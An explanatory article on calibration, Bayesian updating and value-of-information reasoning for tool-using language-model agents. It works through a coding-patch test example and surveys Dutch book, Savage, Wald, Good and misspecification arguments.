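# Calibrated uncertainty and Bayesian updating in language-model agents that choose tools, experts or actions

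## What an agent decides, and what calibration and Bayesian updating mean

A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, that runs in a loop with tools. It can search files, run code, query databases and message people or other models, and after each result it either continues or stops. Most of these steps involve a choice under uncertainty, because the agent cannot be sure that its draft is right or that another search would find anything. The standard approach to such choices in decision theory is called Bayesian. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possibility, revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities.

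Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents need to follow this procedure. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that the software directing an agent's models and tools should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, even if the models themselves do not. They also described the opposing view, that clever prompting or reinforcement learning is enough without explicit probabilities.

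Calibration is the best-known test of an agent's probabilities. If an agent is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% turn out to be true. A calibrated agent may still change its probabilities by the wrong amount when it sees a new result, and one that also updates correctly may ignore its probabilities when it acts. Calibration, updating and action therefore need to be tested separately.

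### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message, which may be an answer or a question. The sequence of actions and results on one task is called a trajectory.

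On each pass, the agent chooses from much the same options. It can choose a tool to call, consult an expert (another model, a specialised agent or a person), ask the user to clarify the request, act on what it already has, escalate the decision to a human, or stop. The part of the system that makes this choice is the controller, or orchestration layer. In Codex, the model's output determines most of these choices, while in other systems a separate program makes them.

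*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude classifying the reasons for stopping. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic took this as a sign of some calibration, but warned that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. The caution is warranted, because an agent that asks whenever a request is long would also ask more on hard tasks.

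An agent can run this loop without anyone writing down a probability or a cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on a core of 120 papers, contrasts the loop with classical planning under uncertainty. Classical methods assume a known model of how the environment changes and how observations arise, so a program can apply Bayes' rule mechanically. Language-model agents generally have no such model. What they have learned about a task is in the language model's parameters and the prompt, and someone has to estimate the quantities that classical methods take as given.

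### Probability, evidence and value

Probability in this setting usually means degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the basic constraints for a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The degrees of belief in them must not be negative and must sum to 1, and the degree of belief in any broader claim is the sum of the degrees of belief in the possibilities where that claim holds. Bets provide a rough link between belief and action. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.75 should find $75 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true.

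Bayes' rule governs how belief in a hypothesis H changes on learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. An agent can apply Bayes' rule by setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. If the evidence fits two possibilities equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

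Beliefs alone do not pick an action. For that the agent needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome would be, and the expected utility of an action averages these numbers by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, given a) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values change to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. An agent therefore needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, not only their order.

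Value of information applies the same arithmetic to the question of whether to find out more before choosing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, wrote it out for an agent that can either put a question to its user or commit to an action, drawing on decision theory from the 1960s. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under the current belief b. For a question q with possible answers y, let b_y be the belief the agent would hold after answer y. Then:

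VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, and commits once no question is worth asking. The same formula applies to a test, a search or a second opinion. Stanford University's teaching slides *Value-of-Information* state two properties that follow. Free information cannot make the decision-maker worse off on average, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. Information that would not change the decision has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. Various theorems aim to show that a rational chooser must follow these rules, but the arithmetic can be done without accepting those theorems.

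### A patch and a test

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the patch being correct. Submitting a correct patch is worth +10, and submitting a wrong one is worth −20. Handing the task to a person is worth 0. The agent can also run a test, which subtracts 1 from its payoff. Correct patches pass the test 90% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time.

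Submitting straight away has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without a test the agent should hand over and take 0. To value the test, begin with the four things that could happen and their probabilities:

| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patch correct | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Patch wrong | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A pass rules out the right-hand column. Dividing the remaining probabilities, 0.54 and 0.08, by their sum, 0.62, gives a probability of 0.87 that the patch is correct and 0.13 that it isn't. Submitting is then worth about 6.13. A fail lowers the probability that the patch is correct to 0.06 / 0.38, or 0.16, so the agent hands over, which is worth 0. Before running the test, the agent therefore expects 0.62 × 6.13 + 0.38 × 0 = 3.8. The best it could get without the test was 0, so the test is worth 3.8, or 2.8 after its cost.

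If the agent instead has an overconfident prior of 0.9 and nothing else changes, submitting at once looks worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With the test, the agent would submit after a pass and hand over after a fail, for an expected value of 7.7 before subtracting the test's cost. The test seems to add only 0.7, which is less than it costs, so the agent skips it and submits. If patches like this one are correct 60% of the time, the true expected value of submitting is −2. The overconfident agent does 4.8 worse per patch than if it had tested first, even though every step of its reasoning after the prior was sound.

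The effect of a wrong probability on the agent's payoff depends on where the thresholds lie. With these payoffs, the agent should never submit without testing when its belief is below 2/3, and the test is worth buying when its belief is between about 0.38 and 0.88. An agent with a prior of 0.8 is also overconfident, but it buys the test, submits after a pass and hands over after a fail, as an agent with the right prior would, so its error doesn't lower its payoff. Above 0.94, even a free test would have no value, since the agent would submit whatever the result.

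The other two kinds of failure can occur even when the prior is accurate. Suppose the agent starts at 0.6, runs the test, sees the patch pass, and raises its belief only to 0.65. That is still below 2/3, so the agent never submits a patch and loses 1 on each one from running the test. Or suppose the agent correctly puts the patch at 0.6 and submits it anyway. It loses as much as it did with the overconfident prior, and checking its stated probabilities would not reveal the mistake.

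In the example, we can compare testing with not testing, but a running agent's record contains only one of the two branches. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images and text, points out that the record shows either what followed a proposed tool call or what followed from skipping it, so nobody can calculate the exact value of information from a single run. The paper draws on the same 1960s theory as Dong and colleagues. One solution is to build tasks in which the value can be computed, as *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does with its benchmark, Ask2Decide. The agent has to plan from incomplete records and can question a person who knows the missing facts. Each decision is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the decision would be if a fact stayed unknown. The benchmark also includes control facts that make no difference to the plan, so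 a good agent does not ask about everything.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single patch either works or does not, so one outcome can hardly show that 0.6 was the wrong number, and measuring accuracy takes many cases. We write c for the stated probability and Y for the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lin and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that the agent states, a fraction p of the cases with c = p have Y = 1.

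Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predictions are from perfect calibration, which scores zero. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and different choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. ECE also tends to come out too high when there are few cases.

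The Brier score needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing about weather forecasts, whose verification had been a subject of controversy for more than half a century. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − Y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states c expects a score of p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest only when c = p, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

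Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The difference matters for an agent. Suppose that 60 out of 100 patches of the earlier kind are correct, and that an agent cannot run the test, so it can only submit each patch or hand it over. Three agents assign confidence in different ways. The first states 0.6 for every patch. The second sorts the patches into two groups of 50, stating 0.9 for a group in which 45 are correct and 0.3 for a group in which 15 are correct. The third uses the same groups but states 0.99 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

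| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every patch | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | +3.5 |
| 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.28 | 0.81 | −2 |

The agent that always states the base rate of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between cases. It hands over all 100 patches, including the group of 50 that were worth submitting because 45 of them were correct. The agent that states 0.99 or 0.8 ranks the patches as well as the best of the three agents but gets the worst result, because both numbers are above the threshold of 2/3 and it submits everything. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct this by relabelling 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.8 as 0.3. Relabelling cannot help the agent that always states 0.6, because it gives every patch the same number. The Brier score is sensitive to both faults,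 and statisticians can split it into a part for calibration, a part for discrimination and a part fixed by the base rate. However, it does not take payoffs into account, so it does not distinguish errors that cross a threshold from errors that do not.

An agent can also be calibrated and still fail to update. Suppose it runs the test on every patch, ignores the results and keeps stating a probability of 0.6. It remains perfectly calibrated over all the patches. An evaluator would notice the failure only by looking separately at the patches that passed, 87% of which are correct.

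### What "belief" can mean for a language model

So far the agent's belief has been a number, but in a real system it is less obvious where that number is. It could be a report, such as the "70%" that a model writes when asked. It could be an internal state, a pattern in the network's activations from which a researcher can read what the model represents as true. Or it could be whatever number best predicts the model's actions. Philosophers call this last position interpretationism. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

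In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist idea experimentally. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case: one asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case underlies all 16 answers, and a higher number can only make a "yes" more likely. If the answers reflect something like a belief, an observer should be able to infer the number from some of them and use it to predict the others.

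For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so for them it matters little whether "belief" means the stated probability or the best predictor of action. The finding covers one-off judgements about a yes-or-no question, with no tools and no sequence of results, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work. High predictability also does not imply accuracy, since the agent that gave every patch a probability of 0.9 and acted on it would be entirely predictable.

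Two runs of one agent on the same patch may hold different beliefs, even though the underlying network is identical. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly from each start. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. A controller can avoid some of this variation by keeping its own estimate outside the model. In a coding example from Papamarkou and colleagues, that estimate is the probability that the candidate code passes all its tests.

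### Uncertainty about the next word and about the task

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Papamarkou and colleagues explain that a controller cannot use these probabilities as its beliefs about the task, because the next token can be nearly certain while the outcome of the task is wide open, and the reverse also happens. A model writing a patch may give a closing bracket a probability close to 1, which has no bearing on whether the patch fixes the bug. It may also give two variable names similar probabilities when either would work.

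Lin and colleagues make the same point about meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, so a model that spreads its probability across them looks uncertain at the level of words even though it isn't uncertain about the capital. Each extra word also lowers the probability of the whole text, which makes longer wordings look less certain. Researchers can estimate the probability of the answer itself by, for example, asking the model for it or sampling repeatedly and grouping the replies by meaning. Grouping an agent's actions is harder than grouping its sentences, because whether two commands are equivalent depends on what they do. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a few characters from one that deletes the project.

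Even at the level of the task, one number may not be enough to choose an action. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the problem itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as the agent learns more. Tools add further uncertainty when they return stale or partial results. The coding agent's 0.6 could come from any of these sources, and each calls for a different step. If the request has two reasonable readings, the agent should ask the user. If it does not know how a library behaves, it should look at the documentation. If the problem is an unreliable test, running it again may help. The value-of-information formula can distinguish these cases, but only if the agent's belief covers the reading of the request and the state of the tools as well as the patch. An agent that has only the 0.6 may run a test that checks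 the patch against the wrong reading of the request.

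## Theorems offered in favour of Bayes-consistent choice

The calculations for the coding agent and its patch assumed that an agent should revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and act to maximise expected utility. Philosophers and statisticians have been trying to prove this since the 1920s. The serious disagreement is about the assumptions of their theorems, not the mathematics, and some of those assumptions fit a program that calls tools rather badly.

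### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 treated an agent's degree of belief in a claim as its fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to each of "the patch is correct" and "the patch is wrong". It will pay $1.20 for a ticket on each claim. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back $1.00 and loses $0.20 whether or not the patch is correct. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

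The general theorem is that a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss to any agent whose prices break the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a method for each axiom. If a price is below $0 or above $1, one ticket is enough. If the agent prices a certainty at less than $1, the bookmaker buys that ticket from it. If two claims cannot both be true and the price for "one or the other" differs from the sum of the separate prices, the bookmaker buys whichever side is cheaper and sells the agent the other. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to a coherent agent, meaning one whose prices obey the axioms.

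An agent can avoid the loss by declining to bet, and coding agents aren't offered bets on their patches anyway. Incoherent prices would also guarantee the agent a gain if the bookmaker took the other side. The encyclopedia adds that two bets can be acceptable separately but not together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both. An agent that can make only one more tool call is in much the same position.

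Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replied that worries about who is betting concern the "dramatic device", not the logic. Ramsey objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, and this applies to a controller even with no bookmaker involved. In the patch example, with the same payoffs and no test available, an agent might assign probability 0.7 to both "correct" and "wrong". If the controller asks whether the patch is correct, it gets 0.7, which is above the threshold of 2/3, and submits the patch. If it asks whether the patch is wrong, it also gets 0.7, infers a 0.3 chance that the patch is correct, and hands over.

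This version of the argument still assumes that an agent's probabilities determine how it values its options. Its standard of coherence is also very strict for questions that logic settles. Whether a fixed program returns the right output on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so a fully coherent agent would have to assign it a probability of 0 or 1 before running anything. A coding agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 is strictly incoherent, even though its estimate is sensible.

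### Bets before and after a result

The argument so far covers probabilities held at one time. David Lewis extended it to updating, and Paul Teller published the extension in 1973. The agent in the earlier example starts at 0.6, sees the test pass and moves only to 0.65. By its own earlier probabilities, it should have moved to 0.54 / 0.62, or 0.871. Before the test, a bookmaker sells the agent three tickets at prices the agent considers fair. If the test passes, the bookmaker buys a fourth ticket from the agent at the agent's new price of $0.65.

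| Bet | Agent pays at the start | Test fails | Passes, patch correct | Passes, patch wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the test passes and the patch is correct | 0.540 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $0.871 if the test fails | 0.331 | 0.871 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.221 if the test passes | 0.137 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Agent sells a $1 ticket on "correct" for $0.65 after a pass | – | 0 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.008 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

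The agent pays $1.008 and gets back $0.871 in every case, so it always loses $0.137. The first two tickets amount to a bet at 0.871 that the patch is correct, with a refund if the test fails. If the test passes, the bookmaker buys the bet back at 0.65. The third ticket spreads the profit so that the bookmaker also gains when the test fails. If the agent planned to update too much instead of too little, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

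Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker must know about the 0.65 in advance. The argument therefore counts against committing to a rule other than Bayes' rule, but not against an agent that has no rule and simply ends up at 0.65. A language model with fixed parameters is more vulnerable to the bookmaker than a person is. If its output involves no random sampling, anyone with a copy can show it a passed test and read off its new probability, so it has a fixed rule even though nobody wrote one down. With sampling, the bookmaker could usually count only on an average profit. Gallow (2019) noted in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that the theorems also need substantial assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive. These hold in the patch example, since the test either passes or fails and the agent learns nothing else.

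### Savage's theorem

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. He began with a set of states, which are the ways the world might be, and a set of outcomes that the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and Savage assumed that the agent has preferences over all possible acts. His first axiom requires these preferences to be complete (of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive. Under the second axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two acts lead to the same result when some event does not occur, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that result is. Suppose two debugging plans both hand the patch to a person if the test fails. An agent that prefers the first plan should still prefer it if both plans instead discarded the patch after a failed test.

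With some further axioms, the agent's preferences match the ranking by expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit (Wikipedia, *Savage's subjective expected utility model*). The proof derives probabilities from choices. If the agent would rather win a prize when the patch is correct than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, it treats "correct" as more likely than heads. Comparisons with finer and finer events, such as long sequences of coin tosses, narrow the probability of "correct" to a single number. Once the probabilities are fixed, the agent's choices among gambles fix the utilities.

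The result implies that an observer can describe a tool-using agent's choices as maximising expected utility if those choices satisfy the axioms, but not that the agent holds the probabilities used in that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make this point, citing Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), among others. An agent's preferences might satisfy the axioms while having little to do with its beliefs, and a different formula might fit the same choices and describe its reasoning better. According to the encyclopedia, however, the expected-utility description is usually the best explanation of such choices.

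In the patch example, two agents with different probabilities and values can make the same choices. One agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the patch being correct and values a correct submission at +10 and a wrong one at −20. Another gives 0.75 and values them at +8 and −32. Submitting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to both, and they make the same decisions about testing, submitting and handing over. Savage's unique probabilities depend on preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts no real agent can choose, such as submitting a correct patch in a state where the patch is wrong. The two agents can't be distinguished from their logs of tool calls, but they could be by asking each to price a ticket that pays $1 if the patch is correct.

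### Completeness and the dispute over coherence theorems

Critics reject completeness more often than any other axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the plausibility of completeness depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds because the agent has to choose something. If they are judgements about which option is better, completeness can fail because an agent may have no judgement either way.

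Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, since any other agent would pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems usually cited and found none that proves this claim about other agents. Neither Savage's theorem nor the earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which takes probabilities as given, involves losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences.

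Thornley's argument relies on distinguishing indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer that pot. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An agent might have a similar gap between an in-house review of medical records (A) and a more accurate review by an outside expert who would see the patients' names (B). Getting the in-house review an hour later (A−) is worse than A, but the agent may also have a gap between A− and B.

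A money pump is meant to exploit this. Since the agent does not prefer A to B, it may give up A for a choice between B and A−. Since it does not prefer B to A−, it may then take A−, leaving it worse off than if it had kept A. Thornley replied that the agent need not do this. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, it would then take B, which its preferences allow. He argued that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

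Many of the replies were about the meaning of "coherence theorem". The term is commonly used more loosely for any result that links a consistency condition to expected utility, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously one in that sense. A more substantive complaint, posted under *There are no coherence theorems*, was that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing Dutch books. That reply did not supply an alternative construction. Thornley's narrower point stands, because a policy can avoid the loss without complete preferences, so the money pump does not establish that preferences must be complete.

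The policy requires the agent to remember which options it has rejected. An agent like Codex could follow it, because it sends its history back to the model at each step, but a controller that looks only at the current state could not and might well end up with the late in-house review. In this example, an agent that follows the policy ends up with A or B, and either choice fits some complete ranking. Its choices would therefore look different from a Bayesian chooser's only across many tasks, or when small improvements failed to change its choice.

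### Undominated rules

Abraham Wald, a statistician, approached the problem without assuming any prior. A decision rule tells the agent what to do for each result it might see. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The patch example has two states, and each rule has an average payoff in each:

| Rule | Patch correct | Patch wrong |
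|---|---|---|
| Submit without testing | 10 | −20 |
| Test, then submit only after a pass | 8 | −5 |
| Hand over without testing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide between submitting and handing over | 5 | −10 |

The testing rule dominates the coin toss, since it does better in both columns. None of the other three rules in the table dominates another.

Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* reports Thomas Ferguson's version of Wald's complete class theorem, which assumes finitely many states and a technical closedness condition. Under these conditions, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule, meaning that it maximises expected utility for some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem may also need to include limits of Bayes rules. *Bayes class and Wald class* describes a version by Wald and Lucien Le Cam that includes these limits "under certain conditions".

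The proof is geometric. Plot each rule as a point, with its payoff for a correct patch on one axis and its payoff for a wrong patch on the other. Choosing at random between two rules gives every point on the line between them, so the possible rules form a convex shape. An undominated rule lies on the upper-right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states, and those weights are the prior. In the example, the best rule along this edge changes from handing over to testing at a prior of about 0.38, and from testing to submitting at about 0.88. These are the same limits within which the test was worth running.

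A controller that follows the testing rule is therefore Bayes-consistent whether or not it contains a probability. However, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, so it cannot be used against Thornley. The theorem is also very permissive. "Always submit" is undominated because it is the best rule for a prior of 0.95, yet it loses an average of 2 per patch if 60% of patches are correct.

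### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result further back, to an unpublished note by Ramsey and to Savage's book.

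Splitting the expected value of each action by test result, leaving out the cost of the test, shows why. Submitting contributes 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.8 from cases where the test passes and 0.06 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = −5.8 from cases where it fails.

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | 3.8 | −5.8 | −2 |
| Hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each result | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

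An agent that will not see the result must choose one row for both columns. An agent that will see it can choose the best entry in each column. If f(j, k) is the entry for action j and result k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every possible result. A tool-using agent should therefore read any relevant output it can get without losing utility, including results already in its history.

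Tool calls usually take time or money, so the theorem rarely settles whether to make one. It also assumes that the agent will later update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent correctly gives a patch a 0.3 probability of working, but raises this to 0.8 after reading any test output. Without the test, it would hand the patch over, for a payoff of 0. With a free test, it submits every time and loses 11 per patch on average, so it would do better to ignore the test.

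Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows that the theorem can fail even when the agent updates and chooses correctly. In one case, a reader learns from a plot summary who the villain of a crime novel is and will no longer enjoy the novel, so the information changes the value of the options. In another, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the chooser would pick unaided. Choosing unaided is then worth $1, while following a note that names the right box with 90% reliability yields only $0.90 on average, so the chooser does better to ignore the note. This second case assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. The first kind of failure is the more ordinary danger for software agents, because running a test may alter the database on which the patch has to work.

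The theorem still holds under some changes to the model of belief. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence, where an observation makes a claim more likely without making it certain, as a blurry screenshot might. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, found that under the existing decision theories they considered plausible, it fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, such as "between 0.4 and 0.7".

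### Updating for accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended Bayes' rule without relying on bets. They treated accuracy as a kind of utility and argued that updating by Bayes' rule has the highest expected accuracy. Their argument needs a strictly proper measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, under which an agent expects its own probabilities to score better than any others.

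The proof considers each possible test result separately. If the test passes, the agent's earlier probabilities imply a 0.871 chance that the patch is correct. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, 0.871 is the best probability to state. The under-updating agent states 0.65 instead, which raises its expected Brier score after a pass from 0.112 to 0.161. The same reasoning applies to a failed test, so the plan with the best expected accuracy sets each new probability to the earlier conditional probability given that result.

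*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) gives a related argument, also credited to Hannes Leitgeb, that evaluates the new probabilities after the evidence has arrived, using the old probabilities of the possibilities that remain. An opponent of Bayes' rule may object that this concedes too much, since those old probabilities are already in the ratios that the rule prescribes. Both arguments also assume that accuracy is what matters about beliefs, but an agent that pays for computation has other things to consider.

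A more practical difficulty is that the expected accuracy is the agent's own estimate. Suppose the test is broken and passes every patch, but the agent thinks wrong patches pass only 20% of the time. After each pass, it raises its probability that the patch is correct from 0.6 to 0.871, as Bayes' rule requires. If 60% of patches are correct, its actual Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.31.

### Coherence, calibration and computation

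An agent can meet the conditions of all these theorems and still be badly calibrated. The agent that started at 0.9 for patches that were correct 60% of the time was coherent. A bookmaker who knew the true frequency could sell it tickets at $0.90 and make an average of $0.30 on each, but this is not a Dutch book because the profit isn't guaranteed. The agent also can't detect the miscalibration from its own probabilities, because if it assigns 0.9 to each of 100 patches, it expects 90 of them to be correct.

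Calibration does not guarantee coherence. In the earlier example of 100 patches, 45 of the first 50 were correct and 15 of the other 50 were. Suppose an agent says 0.6 whenever it is asked whether a patch is correct, but when asked whether a patch is wrong, it says 0.1 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities for a patch never sum to 1.

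In 1931 Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician whom Torsell identifies as a forerunner of Good, showed that more evidence raises the gains a bettor expects. She also showed that more evidence never lowers the gains the bettor actually makes, but for this she had to assume that the bettor's probabilities equal the observed frequencies. An agent also needs this match to get the benefits of Good's theorem in practice, and coherence alone cannot guarantee it.

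The theorems also differ in what they constrain. Those of Savage and Wald concern only the pattern of choices. A developer could write "run the test and submit if it passes" into a controller and satisfy Wald's condition without storing any probabilities. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments apply to probabilities, so they constrain a controller that stores or reports them. Its probabilities should sum to 1, and when new evidence arrives, each should change to its earlier value conditional on that evidence. The controller can use any method of calculation that produces the right probabilities. Good's theorem compares two ways of choosing and supports reading free results, which an agent can do without calculating anything.

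The case for having a controller compute probabilities explicitly is therefore mostly an engineering one. The fixed testing rule works well while about 60% of patches are correct. If a better model raises that figure to 95%, the controller should stop running the test, but it can make that change only if some part of the system keeps an estimate of how often patches work.

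## When the probability model is wrong or too costly, and the rival procedures

### When no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent started with. If none of them is true, the agent can become nearly certain of a false one. Statisticians call this problem misspecification.

Suppose a controller estimates how often its coding model writes correct patches, but considers only two rates, 90% and 40%, and starts with even odds between them. The real rate is 70%. After 300 patches, 210 of them correct, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 8,400 to 1 in favour of 90%, because that record is unlikely at 90% but even less likely at 40%. With the payoffs of the patch example, the controller then stops testing and submits every patch. It earns an average of 1 per patch, whereas testing first would have earned 4.1.

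This controller at least settles on the hypothesis that predicts the data better. Many statisticians expected that to happen generally, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found simple problems where it does not. In one simulation, the true relationship between two variables was a flat line, and the model included polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50. It used the standard assumption that points scatter equally around the curve everywhere, but about half of the points lay exactly on the line at a single position. Given 100 points, Bayesian inference overfitted and predicted badly. It did very well on the scattered points alone, so adding the exact points made the result worse.

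The failure arises because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. If the controller above gave 60% probability to the 90% success rate and 40% to the 40% rate, it would predict a success rate of exactly 70%, although both hypotheses are false. In the simulation, a mixture of many wiggly curves could fit the uneven scatter, which no single curve could do. The mixture predicted well by the measure Bayes' rule uses, so the probability went to curves that were each far from the truth.

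Bayesian inference recovered in these experiments once it had enough data, but recovery took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen inferred that it would never recover with unlimited variables, but they did not prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial problem.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

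new belief ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the belief unchanged. In the curve-fitting example, a value of about 0.4 restored good predictions. The SafeBayes algorithm finds η by trying a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current belief would predict the next point. It then keeps the η with the best total score. Because this score evaluates hypotheses one at a time, wrong hypotheses cannot compensate for one another. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods did not work because those methods score the mixture of hypotheses.

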